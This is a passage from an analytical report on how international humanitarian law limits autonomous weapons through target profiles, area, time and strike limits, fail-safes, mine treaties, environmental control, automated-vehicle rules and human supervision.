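The ICRC counts each time the weapon engages a person or object as a separate attack, and considers all these attacks to begin when the user activates the weapon. Users must generally weigh the military advantage of each attack separately. If they send loitering munitions against several radars as part of one operation against an enemy's air defences, they may consider what each strike contributes to that operation. But they cannot use the value of one target to justify the harm done at another, unrelated one.

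States have not agreed on how long before a strike the legal judgement can be made. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the dominant view is that the judgement must be made closer to the use of force the more changeable the surroundings are and the more likely civilians are to be present.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Neither the ICRC nor SIPRI puts a figure on "reasonable certainty", but a simple calculation with invented numbers can show how much the limits matter.

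Expected wrongful triggers = d × A × T × q

Here d is the number of non-targets the weapon encounters per square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the running time in hours, and q is the chance that the weapon mistakes a given non-target for a target.

| Situation | d | A | T | q | Expected wrongful triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large area, full day | 2 | 100 | 24 | 0.001 | 4.8 |
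| Small area, two hours | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| The same, with nine-tenths of non-targets cleared away | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

In the first case, the weapon encounters 4,800 non-targets and correctly classifies 99.9% of them, but the user should still expect about five wrongful triggers. The limits in the second and third cases reduce that number 1,200-fold without any change to the weapon. To get the same improvement from better recognition alone, the weapon's makers would have to cut the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in 1.2 million.

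If each error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful trigger is about 99% in the first case, 4% in the second and 0.4% in the third. Independence is a generous assumption, because errors often share a cause, such as fog or a local make of tractor that looks like a tank. Imagine a weapon that makes no mistakes on 99 nights and on the hundredth misreads a tenth of the 4,800 objects it meets. Its average is still 4.8 per night, but a user who had watched it for three months might well believe it was perfect, and then it would misfire 480 times. (A real weapon would run out of ammunition first.)

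The calculation also assumes that the user knows d and q. Tests can provide q only for conditions like those tested, and an enemy may try to raise it by disguising civilian vehicles or jamming sensors. The calculation leaves out bystanders near genuine targets, and targets that stop being lawful, such as a tank whose crew is surrendering. It also ignores that a weapon that searches a tenth of the area for a twelfth of the time will find fewer enemy tanks.

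The calculation also does not determine how low the result has to be. An army that carried out 250 operations like the third one should expect one wrongful trigger. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the weapon would hit and what the operation is for, so a person still has to decide.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

If the user has no idea what q is, the calculation is useless. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

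The proposal covers two kinds of weapons. Some are unpredictable by design, so no user could direct them at a specific military objective anywhere. The ICRC considers these indiscriminate by nature and therefore already unlawful. Others are predictable only in some places. A commander who activates one without knowing what else in the area could trigger it is carrying out an indiscriminate attack, even if the same weapon would be lawful at sea. To avoid this, users must know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, and how weather, darkness and enemy countermeasures affect both. The ICRC compares this to guided bombs, whose users must know whether the bomb steers by satellite signals, which an enemy can spoof, or by laser, which smoke can block.

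The ICRC's clearest case of an unpredictable weapon is one that changes its behaviour after activation, which Wood rightly excludes too. But the ICRC's list of weapons with probably unpredictable effects also includes "those which incorporate machine learning". That would cover even an image classifier that its developers trained, froze and tested before deployment. Nobody may be able to explain why the classifier identifies a particular shape as a tank, but its developers can measure how often it is wrong. A rule that requires users to both predict and explain a system's behaviour would therefore exclude many more systems than a rule that requires only prediction. Those systems would include today's AI agents, which also run on machine learning, if the same rule were applied beyond weapons.

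Explanation is still worth asking for, because a measured error rate holds only in conditions like those it was measured in, and someone who understands why the classifier makes mistakes is more likely to notice when conditions have changed. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of certain swarms, whose behaviour emerges from many interacting machines, because their performance is known only as a set of probabilities. This argument is weaker, since soldiers also know the accuracy of artillery only as probabilities. A commander needs probabilities measured in conditions close enough to the real ones, and these are much harder to get for a swarm than for artillery.

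### Whether better technology would relax the limits

Replying to the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*, Schmitt and Thurnher take the view that the limits depend on the state of technology. They argue that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is lawful where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. They compare it to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War, which were too inaccurate to use against cities but lawful against troops in open desert. Such a weapon would have to operate only within a set area and, arguably, for a set time, since few places are always free of civilians.

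Schmitt and Thurnher expect that software could eventually take over more of the judgement. A person might decide that in intense fighting, destroying a tank justifies the death of at most one civilian, and program this limit into the weapon. Later versions might let the operator change the limit by radio, or raise it automatically on finding a large group of tanks or a tank heading for the front. Designers could also set a level of doubt above which the weapon would not attack. Its doubt that a figure is a combatant would rise if the figure were the size of a child and fall if the figure were firing a gun. They concede that machines are unlikely to assess military advantage well by themselves soon, and that for the immediate future people will decide whether an attack is proportionate.

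Their main legal argument is that the standard is reasonableness, and that nobody should hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing.

The opposing view is that IHL requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. Boulanin and colleagues cite Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy, as an example. On this view, whether harm is excessive is a value judgement, and the law assigns it to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Software may inform these people but cannot replace them, so they will always need strict limits to make up for not knowing the specific target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find similar divisions among governments.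 The United States, Russia, Britain and Australia lean towards the technological view, while Switzerland, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group including Austria, Brazil and Mexico hold that people must make these judgements.

The *Vincennes* is good evidence that a human decision is not always more accurate, but it does not refute the claim that a human must decide, because that claim is about who has the duty, not who makes fewer mistakes. However, a person does make a judgement when setting a limit of one civilian per tank, though that judgement may not stay valid as the war changes. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves observe that destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so five civilian deaths might be proportionate at first and excessive later. The two views would hardly differ over a weapon that runs for ten minutes with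 a cautious limit, but would differ sharply over one that runs for a month and adjusts its own limits.

They also agree that the user must consider the alternatives. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if another readily available weapon would achieve the same result with less civilian harm. The ICRC adds that users cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the autonomous weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene. If they could feasibly use a slower weapon that allowed intervention, the law may require them to choose it.

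### A human reason for each use of force

Ethicists who want a human to reason about every use of force would object even if every strike were lawful. Tighter limits make it less likely that the wrong person dies, but they do not ensure that a human has a reason for killing each particular person.

Boulanin and colleagues explain that the objection concerns how people decide to use force, not only the results. Whoever uses force should be able to give their reasons, and others should be able to challenge them. The user of an autonomous weapon may make the decision hours before a death and kilometres away from it, and may come to feel that the machine is responsible. Christof Heyns told a CCW meeting in 2016 that such weapons reduce people to "zeros and ones".

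The user also loses the chance to show mercy. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in Afghanistan. A young girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although a machine programmed to kill might legally have done so. A commander could program a weapon to spare children, but only in situations someone had foreseen.

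Taken literally, the objection would also rule out ordinary artillery. Gunners who shell a barracks do not know whom they will kill, and have no reason to kill one soldier there rather than another. Defenders of the objection can reply that the gunners at least chose that building at that moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon leaves both the target and the time open. Tight limits reduce this difference, because a weapon that can strike only one barracks within the next two minutes is not very different from a shell. The objection is much more persuasive against a weapon that spends hours searching a wide area for individual people.

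The view that each killing needs a human reason has least force when the target has nobody inside, such as a missile or drone. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that even a strict version of this view might allow attacks on such targets. But the ICRC would also permit autonomous weapons to attack tanks and warships, which have crews. For anyone who holds this view, knowing that the target is a machine is therefore not enough to decide whether the weapon may attack it.

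## Setting limits on the system: task, area, duration, effects and shutdown

A planner usually starts by limiting the type of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and then has to decide where it may operate, for how long, how many times it may strike and what will make it stop. Designers decide which of these limits a weapon can have, and users choose the values for each mission. Boulanin and colleagues regard users' ability to restrict these parameters as the most basic design requirement. If a manufacturer has fixed a drone's search time at six hours, a commander who can foresee conditions for only twenty minutes has to switch it off by hand or use something else.

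### Targets that are military by nature

Under IHL, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Warships, tanks, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature. A bridge is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective when enemy troops are about to cross it. A hotel can also become one when an army houses soldiers there.

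The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the legal status of such objects is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. If a commander activates a weapon at dawn and it strikes at noon, an enemy warship that was a lawful target at dawn almost certainly still is one. But a bridge that was a lawful target because an armoured column was heading for it may no longer be one, since the column may have turned back and the people crossing at noon may be refugees. The weapon would strike the bridge anyway, because the bridge's shape and radar reflection would not have changed.

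Sensors can also distinguish such targets more easily. The ICRC's example is a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. Trucks that soldiers have taken over are harder to distinguish because they look much like civilian trucks.

The rule would put many lawful targets out of bounds for autonomous weapons. This hardly matters for bridges, because a bridge stays where it is and a commander who knows that troops are about to cross can select it and attack with an ordinary guided missile. Boulanin and colleagues would not exclude bridges, but they would require real-time control over the surroundings for as long as the weapon runs. The rule matters more for vehicles. An army whose enemy moves around in pickup trucks would need a person to select each truck, which is slow and may be impossible if the enemy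 jams the radio link. The ICRC accepts this drawback because a general profile is least reliable for such trucks.

The ICRC would rule out using autonomous weapons against people. A person's status can change within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to fire it. The wounded are no easier to recognise, since they may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. When the ICRC (2021) reviewed existing practice, it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except anti-personnel mines.

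### The target profile and the no-strike list

Once planners have chosen a type of target, someone has to write a profile of it in terms that sensors can measure, such as weight, heat, speed or electromagnetic signature. A narrow profile reduces uncertainty about which objects can trigger the weapon. Designers build in the basic profile, and mission planners may be able to narrow it.

The ICRC warns that a target profile meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers may also fit cars and buses. Adding criteria reduces such errors, but it also makes the weapon miss more real targets. Suppose that a shape test and a heat test each wrongly accept one civilian vehicle in 50 and correctly recognise 90% of real targets. If their errors are independent, a weapon that requires both will accept only one civilian vehicle in 2,500, but it will recognise only 81% of real targets. Soldiers whose weapons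 repeatedly fail to recognise enemy tanks will be tempted to loosen the profile. The enemy can also exploit the profile by hiding a tank's heat or making decoys that fit it.

A no-strike list specifies places and objects that the weapon must not attack even if they match the target profile. Boulanin and colleagues mention schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. Users compile the list from maps and intelligence, if the designer has made this possible. The list removes the risk of striking places that users already know about, but it cannot protect a newly opened clinic or a moving ambulance. Each listed building also needs a margin around it, because a strike on a tank beside a hospital can still damage the hospital. The list may also give users false confidence, because a building's absence shows only that nobody added it.

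### Area and running time

Limits on area reduce uncertainty about where a strike will happen and what the weapon might meet on the way. The user can fix the weapon in place, steer it by remote control while it selects its own targets, or program a boundary it may not cross. Limits on running time reduce the chance that the situation changes before a strike. The weapon can have a built-in timer, or the user can switch it on for only a short period.

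Limits on area and duration both reduce the number of non-targets the weapon encounters, as in the calculation in the previous section, but shrinking the area does little to keep a commander's knowledge of it up to date. A commander who surveys a small field at six in the evening will know it much less well by midnight. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want strict limits on duration for any autonomous weapon, and even narrower profiles and areas for those that have to run for a long time.

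They do not propose a maximum in hours or square kilometres, because the right figure depends on the weapon and the place. An hour over open ocean may be safer than a minute above a market. A sensible user will also enable the weapon's ability to attack only when it is needed. For example, if a drone takes forty minutes to reach its search area, the user can leave that function off until it arrives.

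Area limits fail when the weapon misjudges its own position, which an enemy can cause by jamming or faking satellite signals. They can also fail because they are badly defined. If a boundary applies to the drone but not to its targets, a drone just inside the line could fire a missile at something several kilometres outside it. A limit on running time should depend on how long the commander's information remains good, but it is often tempting to rely on the fuel supply instead. A drone with enough fuel for nine hours could still be flying after that information is out of date.

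### The number and size of strikes

A cap on the number of strikes limits how much harm a repeated error can do. The imaginary weapon in the previous section misread 480 objects in one night, but with a cap of two it could have struck only two of them. The ICRC wants such a cap in its proposed treaty. Limiting the size of each strike also makes it easier to foresee who nearby might get hurt. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know at least the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver in an attack. Designers determine the warhead, and users choose a suitable one and decide how many rounds to load.

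A cap on the number of strikes does not make the first strike more likely to be correct. It is also easy to get around if it applies to each drone separately, since fifty drones with one strike each can do as much damage as one drone with fifty. The cap therefore has to cover the whole operation. Even small warheads can have large effects if they hit a truck full of ammunition or cut the power to a water plant. International humanitarian law requires attackers to consider such indirect harm if they could reasonably foresee it.

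### What armed forces do now

Air and missile defences, such as the Phalanx and C-RAM, have the tightest limits. The operator decides where, when and for how long the system runs, and which kinds of object it may engage. Most autonomous weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods, according to the ICRC, and many do not move.

Active protection systems defend tanks and other vehicles against anti-tank missiles and rockets. Each system has a narrow target profile and defends only the vehicle that carries it. But the vehicle moves, so its surroundings can change from an empty road to a crowded street while the system's settings stay the same. The crew can switch the system off when using it would be a problem, for instance when their own infantry are walking alongside.

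Loitering munitions have looser limits because their purpose is to search. Boulanin and colleagues described them in 2020 as the only truly offensive autonomous weapons in use. Some have autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles. Radars are good targets for such weapons because they are military by nature and can be detected by their transmissions. Military vehicles are much harder to distinguish from civilian ones, and a munition that searches a wide area for them for hours lacks most of the safeguards that a narrow task provides for a ship's gun. Users of most loitering munitions are therefore meant to watch them and be able to intervene.

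These limits depend on how militaries choose to use their weapons as much as on the technology. An order can remove the need for an operator's approval in some weapons, and a navy that now uses its guns only against missiles could likewise widen the range of targets without buying new equipment.

### Rules for stopping, returning and self-destructing

Fail-safe rules determine what happens when another limit fails. Designers build in the mechanism, and users adjust it before launch. If the weapon leaves its area, exceeds its time or malfunctions, the mechanism may make it stop, return to a set place or destroy itself. The safest response depends on the weapon. A mine can become inert where it lies, but a drone that stops in mid-air falls on whatever is below, and one that returns may bring a live warhead back to its own troops.

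Losing the radio link is the hardest case. If drones must return whenever the link fails, an enemy with a jammer can send them all home. The ICRC lists the ability to continue an attack without communications among the military advantages that supporters claim for autonomous weapons, and a buyer who wants this ability will not want a weapon that stops as soon as it loses contact. A time limit is a reasonable compromise because it lets the weapon continue without a link, but only for as long as the commander's original assessment can be expected to hold.

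The mechanism can also fail, so the ICRC wants any weapon that nobody can supervise to have two mechanisms, one that destroys or neutralises it and a back-up that deactivates it.

### Limits that treaties already put into numbers

The idea of limiting duration comes from the law on mines, where states have been setting time limits for more than a century. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Its text, as published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines that break loose and torpedoes that miss must become harmless at once. Mines that remain anchored have no fixed deadline, and the parties only undertake to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

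The one-hour rule is exact, but the convention applies only if every state in the war is a party to it. A historical study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that it has therefore never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which explode without contact. The study still finds that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

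The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), also known as CCW Amended Protocol II, is the main text that sets numerical limits for land mines. It distinguishes self-destruction from self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery permanently runs out. Self-deactivation is a good back-up because the battery runs out even if the self-destruction mechanism has jammed.

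The protocol's technical annex allows no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. After 120 days, self-destruction and the back-up mechanism together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand still working. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days and up to ten after 120. The back-up would then have to disable 99% of the mines that failed to self-destruct.

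All anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver from a distance must meet this standard. Mines that soldiers lay by hand are exempt if they are in a fenced and guarded area that the army clears before leaving. Some mines that throw fragments in one direction may go without the fence for up to 72 hours, provided that they are right next to the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away. (States that joined the 1997 mine ban may not use anti-personnel mines at all.)

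The protocol is much weaker on anti-vehicle mines. Those delivered from a distance need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the mine must stop working once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC borrows this military-purpose test for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise. The deadlines for anti-personnel mines would have been a better choice, because engineers can test whether nine mines in ten destroy themselves within 30 days, whereas a commander can always argue that a weapon still serves some purpose.

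The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets numerical limits on a weapon's effects instead of its running time. It bans munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. However, it exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A munition that meets all these conditions is legally not a cluster munition, although the ICRC describes them as requirements for cluster munitions.

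In this treaty, the ability to find a target counts in a weapon's favour. A few submunitions that each search for one vehicle are less likely to devastate a whole area, or to leave it full of unexploded bombs, than hundreds that fall at random. But the treaty caps the number of submunitions in each munition, not the total used in an attack. A battery that fires 20 shells with nine submunitions each releases 180.

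### When the target changes and the readings do not

All these limits rely on measurements, and a requisitioned truck gives the same measurements after it returns to civilian use. The rule about objects that are military by nature does not fully solve this problem, because armies use some armoured personnel carriers as ambulances, with the same hull and engine as those that carry troops. A weapon that recognises the vehicle by its shape and heat would strike both, although medical vehicles are protected from attack.

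A designer could add a camera to detect a red cross. This would help unless mud covered the cross or the enemy painted crosses on its tanks, and it would not protect a crew climbing out to surrender. Each added criterion covers only cases that someone has foreseen. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon may support human judgement but cannot replace it, and that in most combat they will not be enough to ensure that an attack is lawful. The ICRC similarly holds that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the user's duty to take precautions.

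A planner who expects armoured ambulances can still make good use of the parameters, for example by limiting the weapon to ten minutes and one stretch of road. But the planner must first find out by other means whether the enemy is evacuating its wounded along that road.

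## Controlling the environment the system works in

A planner who worries about armoured ambulances does not have to solve the problem through the weapon's settings. The planner could put the weapon beside a different road, or the two armies could agree that ambulances will keep off this one until morning. Either way, the weapon stays the same, but it can no longer meet an ambulance. This is what Boulanin and colleagues mean by control over the environment. Users either choose a setting that is already empty or arrange one by keeping civilians out. (Someone who tests an AI agent on computers with no outside connection is also controlling its environment.)

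Choosing a setting requires good information, and arranging one also requires enough control of the place to keep people out and enough staff to keep them out over time.

### At sea, in the air and on land

Most autonomous weapons operate in places that already have few civilians. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the sea and the surroundings of military bases as examples. A navy can further reduce the risk to civilians by choosing waters far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. If it has to operate nearer to them, it can declare an exclusion zone, broadcast its boundaries by radio, and send patrols to turn back ships that come too close.

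During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared a zone extending 200 nautical miles around the islands and announced that it would treat any ship or aircraft there without permission as hostile. The zone covered about 430,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Germany, so patrols probably couldn't have checked all of it for fishing boats. A declaration also doesn't change anyone's legal status, so a fishing crew that missed the broadcast is still civilian. Boulanin and colleagues stress that users must still make the judgements IHL requires, whatever they have done to clear the area.

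An army can close the airspace around an air-defence system, notify pilots, watch the area by radar and warn off any aircraft that approaches. Airliners help by following filed routes and carrying transponders that identify them. But at 900 kilometres an hour an airliner covers 15 kilometres in a minute, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. The crew of the *Vincennes* sent radio warnings before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but they sent most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

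On land, the usual ways to keep people out are fences, warning signs and voice warnings. They work best where people already expect to be kept out, such as at the edge of an air base or a fortified border. Some countries have put sentry guns in such places. The guns detect people by themselves, but the ICRC found in 2019 that a human still had to authorise them to fire. Elsewhere, people may have homes, fields or relatives on the other side of a fence and will keep trying to reach them.

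All these warnings also reach the enemy. This hardly matters for an air-defence battery, which may deter attackers better if they know about it. But a public notice of where and when a loitering munition will search for tanks would defeat the weapon's purpose. IHL requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and an attacker who needs surprise will usually rely on that exception. Users of offensive weapons therefore mostly have to find places that are already empty of civilians.

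### Four properties of a setting

Boulanin and colleagues judge a setting by four properties:

- Predictability is how well the user can foresee what will be in the area and how that will change during the attack. It depends on the size and complexity of the area and on whether civilians are present.
- Observability is how well the user can survey the area beforehand and keep watching it while the weapon runs. It suffers if the user loses the communication link.
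- Controllability is how far the user can actually keep civilians out. It also covers soldiers who surrender or are wounded during the attack, since the user must not endanger them either.
- Adversarial character is how far an opponent can interfere with the weapon or with the user's measures.

The open sea and a town differ in almost every respect.

| Property | Open sea, far from shipping lanes | Inhabited town |
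|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Good for some hours, because few ships pass and they move slowly | Poor, because people and vehicles come and go all day |
| Observability | Good on the surface, with radar and aircraft; poor under water | Poor, because buildings hide most of the people |
| Controllability | Fairly good if patrols can turn ships away | Poor, because many residents cannot or will not leave |
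| Adversarial character | Depends on the enemy's ships, aircraft and jammers | High, because enemy troops can hide, set traps and mix with residents |

Most of these advantages of the sea disappear in a busy strait. An army can try to make a town more like the open sea by ordering residents to leave, but some old and sick people usually stay, along with their carers, and they remain civilians. The town may then look empty from the air, so a commander could feel certain that everyone has left when families are still in the cellars.

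The scheme has no scores or thresholds. Boulanin and colleagues conclude only that the less users can predict, observe and control a setting, the more they must rely on human supervision and limits on the weapon. The ICRC wants a treaty to go further and allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which would rule out towns. The ICRC's position is more convincing for towns, where supervision cannot make up for much because walls hide residents from the commander before the attack and from whoever is watching during it.

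### What an opponent can do

An enemy who jams the communication link can stop the user from watching the area, so nobody learns that a bus has driven into it. Decoys that look like tanks to the weapon's sensors can draw its fire towards a village. Enemy soldiers can also pull down fences or drive their vehicles among civilian traffic. If they know the weapon operates only in empty places, they can park their tanks beside occupied houses. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker must still take those civilians into account.

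Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect users to plan for losing the link, with target limits and a fail-safe mechanism that work without it. In 2020 they thought autonomous weapons could work safely and reliably without direct supervision in only a few situations, mainly where users knew the environment in advance and could predict or control it, and the enemy had little chance to deceive the weapon.

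Hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are more likely in war than in peacetime, and the ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in wartime. A weapon may perform perfectly on a test range partly because nobody there is trying to deceive it.

### Landmines

Mines are the longest-running test of environmental control. Soldiers cannot supervise or recall an ordinary mine once it is laid, so any protection for civilians has to come from the mine's design or its surroundings.

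States tried early on to limit the harm from mines by controlling the area around them. The 1907 convention on sea mines required a state that stopped watching its anchored mines to notify ship owners of the danger zones, though only as soon as military needs allowed. On land, a 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted hand-laid mines in populated areas and listed signs, sentries, warnings and fences as possible ways to protect civilians. According to the ICRC, states soon decided that this was not enough. In 1996 they made marking, fencing and guarding compulsory for anti-personnel mines that did not meet the new self-destruction standard.

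The 1996 rules even set a minimum size for the signs, which had to be red or orange with a reflecting yellow border. The rules excused an army from marking, fencing and monitoring a minefield, though, if enemy action had forced it out of the area. This exception was probably unavoidable, since soldiers cannot repair a fence behind enemy lines. But front lines often move, so the exception applied in situations where civilians were likely to lose their protection.

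Boulanin and colleagues conclude that signs, landmarks and fences proved ineffective at reducing the risk mines pose to civilians. Mines can stay live for decades after the unit that laid them has left, and over that time fences need repairs, signs fade, floods carry mines out of the marked area, and farmers need the land. If an army maintains a fence for two years around mines that last for twenty, the fence protects people for only a tenth of the time the mines are live, and those may be the years when most of the residents have fled.

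According to UN News (2025), mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, the highest figure in four years, and 90% of them were civilians. The total includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines. The danger to civilians increases when displaced families return to contaminated land, where children are especially vulnerable.

In 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether, and the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then. The treaty still requires members to fence known minefields, but only until they have cleared them. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

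This history shows that environmental control lasts only as long as someone maintains it, so a weapon should not be able to strike after that person has left. An air-defence gun can meet this condition fairly easily, because its crew can watch the airspace while the gun is on and switch it off before they leave. The same history does not prove that fences never work, because many armies never put them up, and much of the mine-laying took place in civil wars, to which the 1980 protocol did not apply.

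### Looser limits in recent conflicts

In a summary added to its position paper in March 2026, the ICRC repeats its warning that armed forces are relaxing their limits on where autonomous weapons are used and what they target. It gives few concrete cases, but cites a 2021 report on Libya in which UN investigators described drones and loitering munitions attacking retreating troops. The investigators said some of these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not make clear whether any had selected a target by itself.

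The evidence is much stronger for mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, causing thousands of casualties, and that its forces have modified commercial quadcopter drones to deliver them. A drone can drop a mine on a road or in a garden that no soldier will fence off.

Other states are giving up the ban. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend its obligations under the mine ban treaty until the war ends, a step Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The departing states cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The treaty had 166 members before these withdrawals.

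For more advanced weapons, it is harder to say how far practice has changed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its undated *Frequently asked questions*, calls Gaza and Ukraine testbeds for growing autonomy, but acknowledges that there were no verified reports of weapons choosing and attacking targets from sensor data without human approval. It must mean newer weapons, since mines have always done this. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC still described machines autonomously targeting humans as a line the world was "dangerously close" to crossing (Al-Monitor, 2026).

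### The operational design domain of automated vehicles

Civilian engineers also restrict where autonomous machines may work. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself, such as road type, speed and weather.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver. When it came into force on 22 January 2021, it allowed a car to drive itself only in a single lane at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This mostly meant traffic jams on motorways. Motorways are in effect exclusion zones that road authorities had already built and continue to maintain.

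Governments soon widened the limits. Germany proposed a maximum of 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation was in force. Many other countries were rather supportive, but Switzerland objected, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. In November 2021 governments extended the regulation to trucks, buses and coaches, as Future Transport-News reported. They approved the higher speed and lane changes in June 2022, and according to GlobalAutoRegs both took effect on 4 January 2023. The restriction to separated roads without pedestrians or cyclists remained.

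The maximum speed had slightly more than doubled, but the distance a car needs to stop increased much more. A car braking at five metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. Its sensors therefore have to detect obstacles from much farther away. The amendment also added vehicle requirements, including rules on how cars respond to emergency vehicles and what data they record.

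In June 2026, governments adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires manufacturers to show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Limits on cars have therefore loosened too, but governments debated the changes, published them and set dates for them. A commander, by contrast, can extend a weapon's area of operation with an order that nobody outside the armed forces sees. Road authorities also keep motorways separate from other traffic year after year, and few people try to make the cars on them crash.

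## Deciding what human supervision remains

A planner who has limited an autonomous weapon and its surroundings still has to decide how much human supervision to keep, and judge whether the supervisor could prevent a wrongful strike. Most autonomous weapons have someone who watches them and can stop them. The 2021 UN regulation on automated driving also kept a person in the driver's seat, even on motorways. The car could steer and brake by itself, but the driver had to take over when it signalled a problem.

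### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC holds that supervision works only if the operator is continuously aware of the situation, has enough time to intervene, and has a mechanism for doing so. Boulanin and colleagues also expect the operator to understand the system and to have a communication link with a short delay. That makes five conditions:

- Awareness of the situation: the supervisor has to know what the weapon is doing and what is near its target. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three levels of awareness. An operator perceives a bus on the screen, understands that it probably carries civilians, and foresees that it will be beside the target when the weapon fires.
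- Understanding of the system: the supervisor has to know the weapon's settings and weaknesses well enough to predict what it will do next.
- A working link: the delay between the supervisor's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.
- Time to act: the supervisor needs long enough to notice a problem, think about it and respond.
- A means of stopping the weapon: this may be a veto over one strike, a way to take over the controls, or a switch that turns everything off.

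An arrangement can fail even if it nearly meets all five conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon alerts its supervisor 20 seconds before it fires. The video arrives two seconds late. The supervisor needs six seconds to look at the right screen, eight to understand the scene and three to decide, and the command to stop takes another two seconds to reach the weapon. The command arrives after 21 seconds, one second too late, even though the supervisor was alert and the equipment worked. If two weapons send alerts at the same time, the second has almost no supervision.

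The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to respond before an attack. This rule is sensible for a drone searching for tanks, because the drone can usually wait. But it would make a ship's last defence against missiles useless, because the missile would hit before the operator's time to respond was up.

Stopping an autonomous system can also be dangerous, as it can be for a drone in mid-air. A self-driving car that stops suddenly on a busy motorway may cause the crash it was meant to avoid. Designers therefore have to work out when a person can safely take over, as well as provide a stop button.

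### How supervision fails

People supervise machines badly, mainly because nobody can pay close attention for hours while nothing happens. Boulanin and colleagues describe four problems.

Automation bias, or over-trust, is the tendency to rely too much on a machine and assume that its information is correct. Under-trust is the tendency to ignore correct information or override the machine without good reason. It often develops after many false alarms, or when a display is easy to misread. Out-of-the-loop control problems occur when an operator who has been inactive for a long time cannot work out what is happening in an emergency in time to respond. The "moral buffer" is a shift of responsibility to the machine, in which operators come to regard it as a legitimate authority and feel less answerable for what it does.

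Over-trust and under-trust are partly reasonable responses to a system's record. An operator who has seen a system identify 10,000 objects correctly has little reason to check the next one. After 49 false alarms, an operator also has some reason to ignore the fiftieth alarm. Better technology therefore does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Puscas cites what researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to be ready when it fails.

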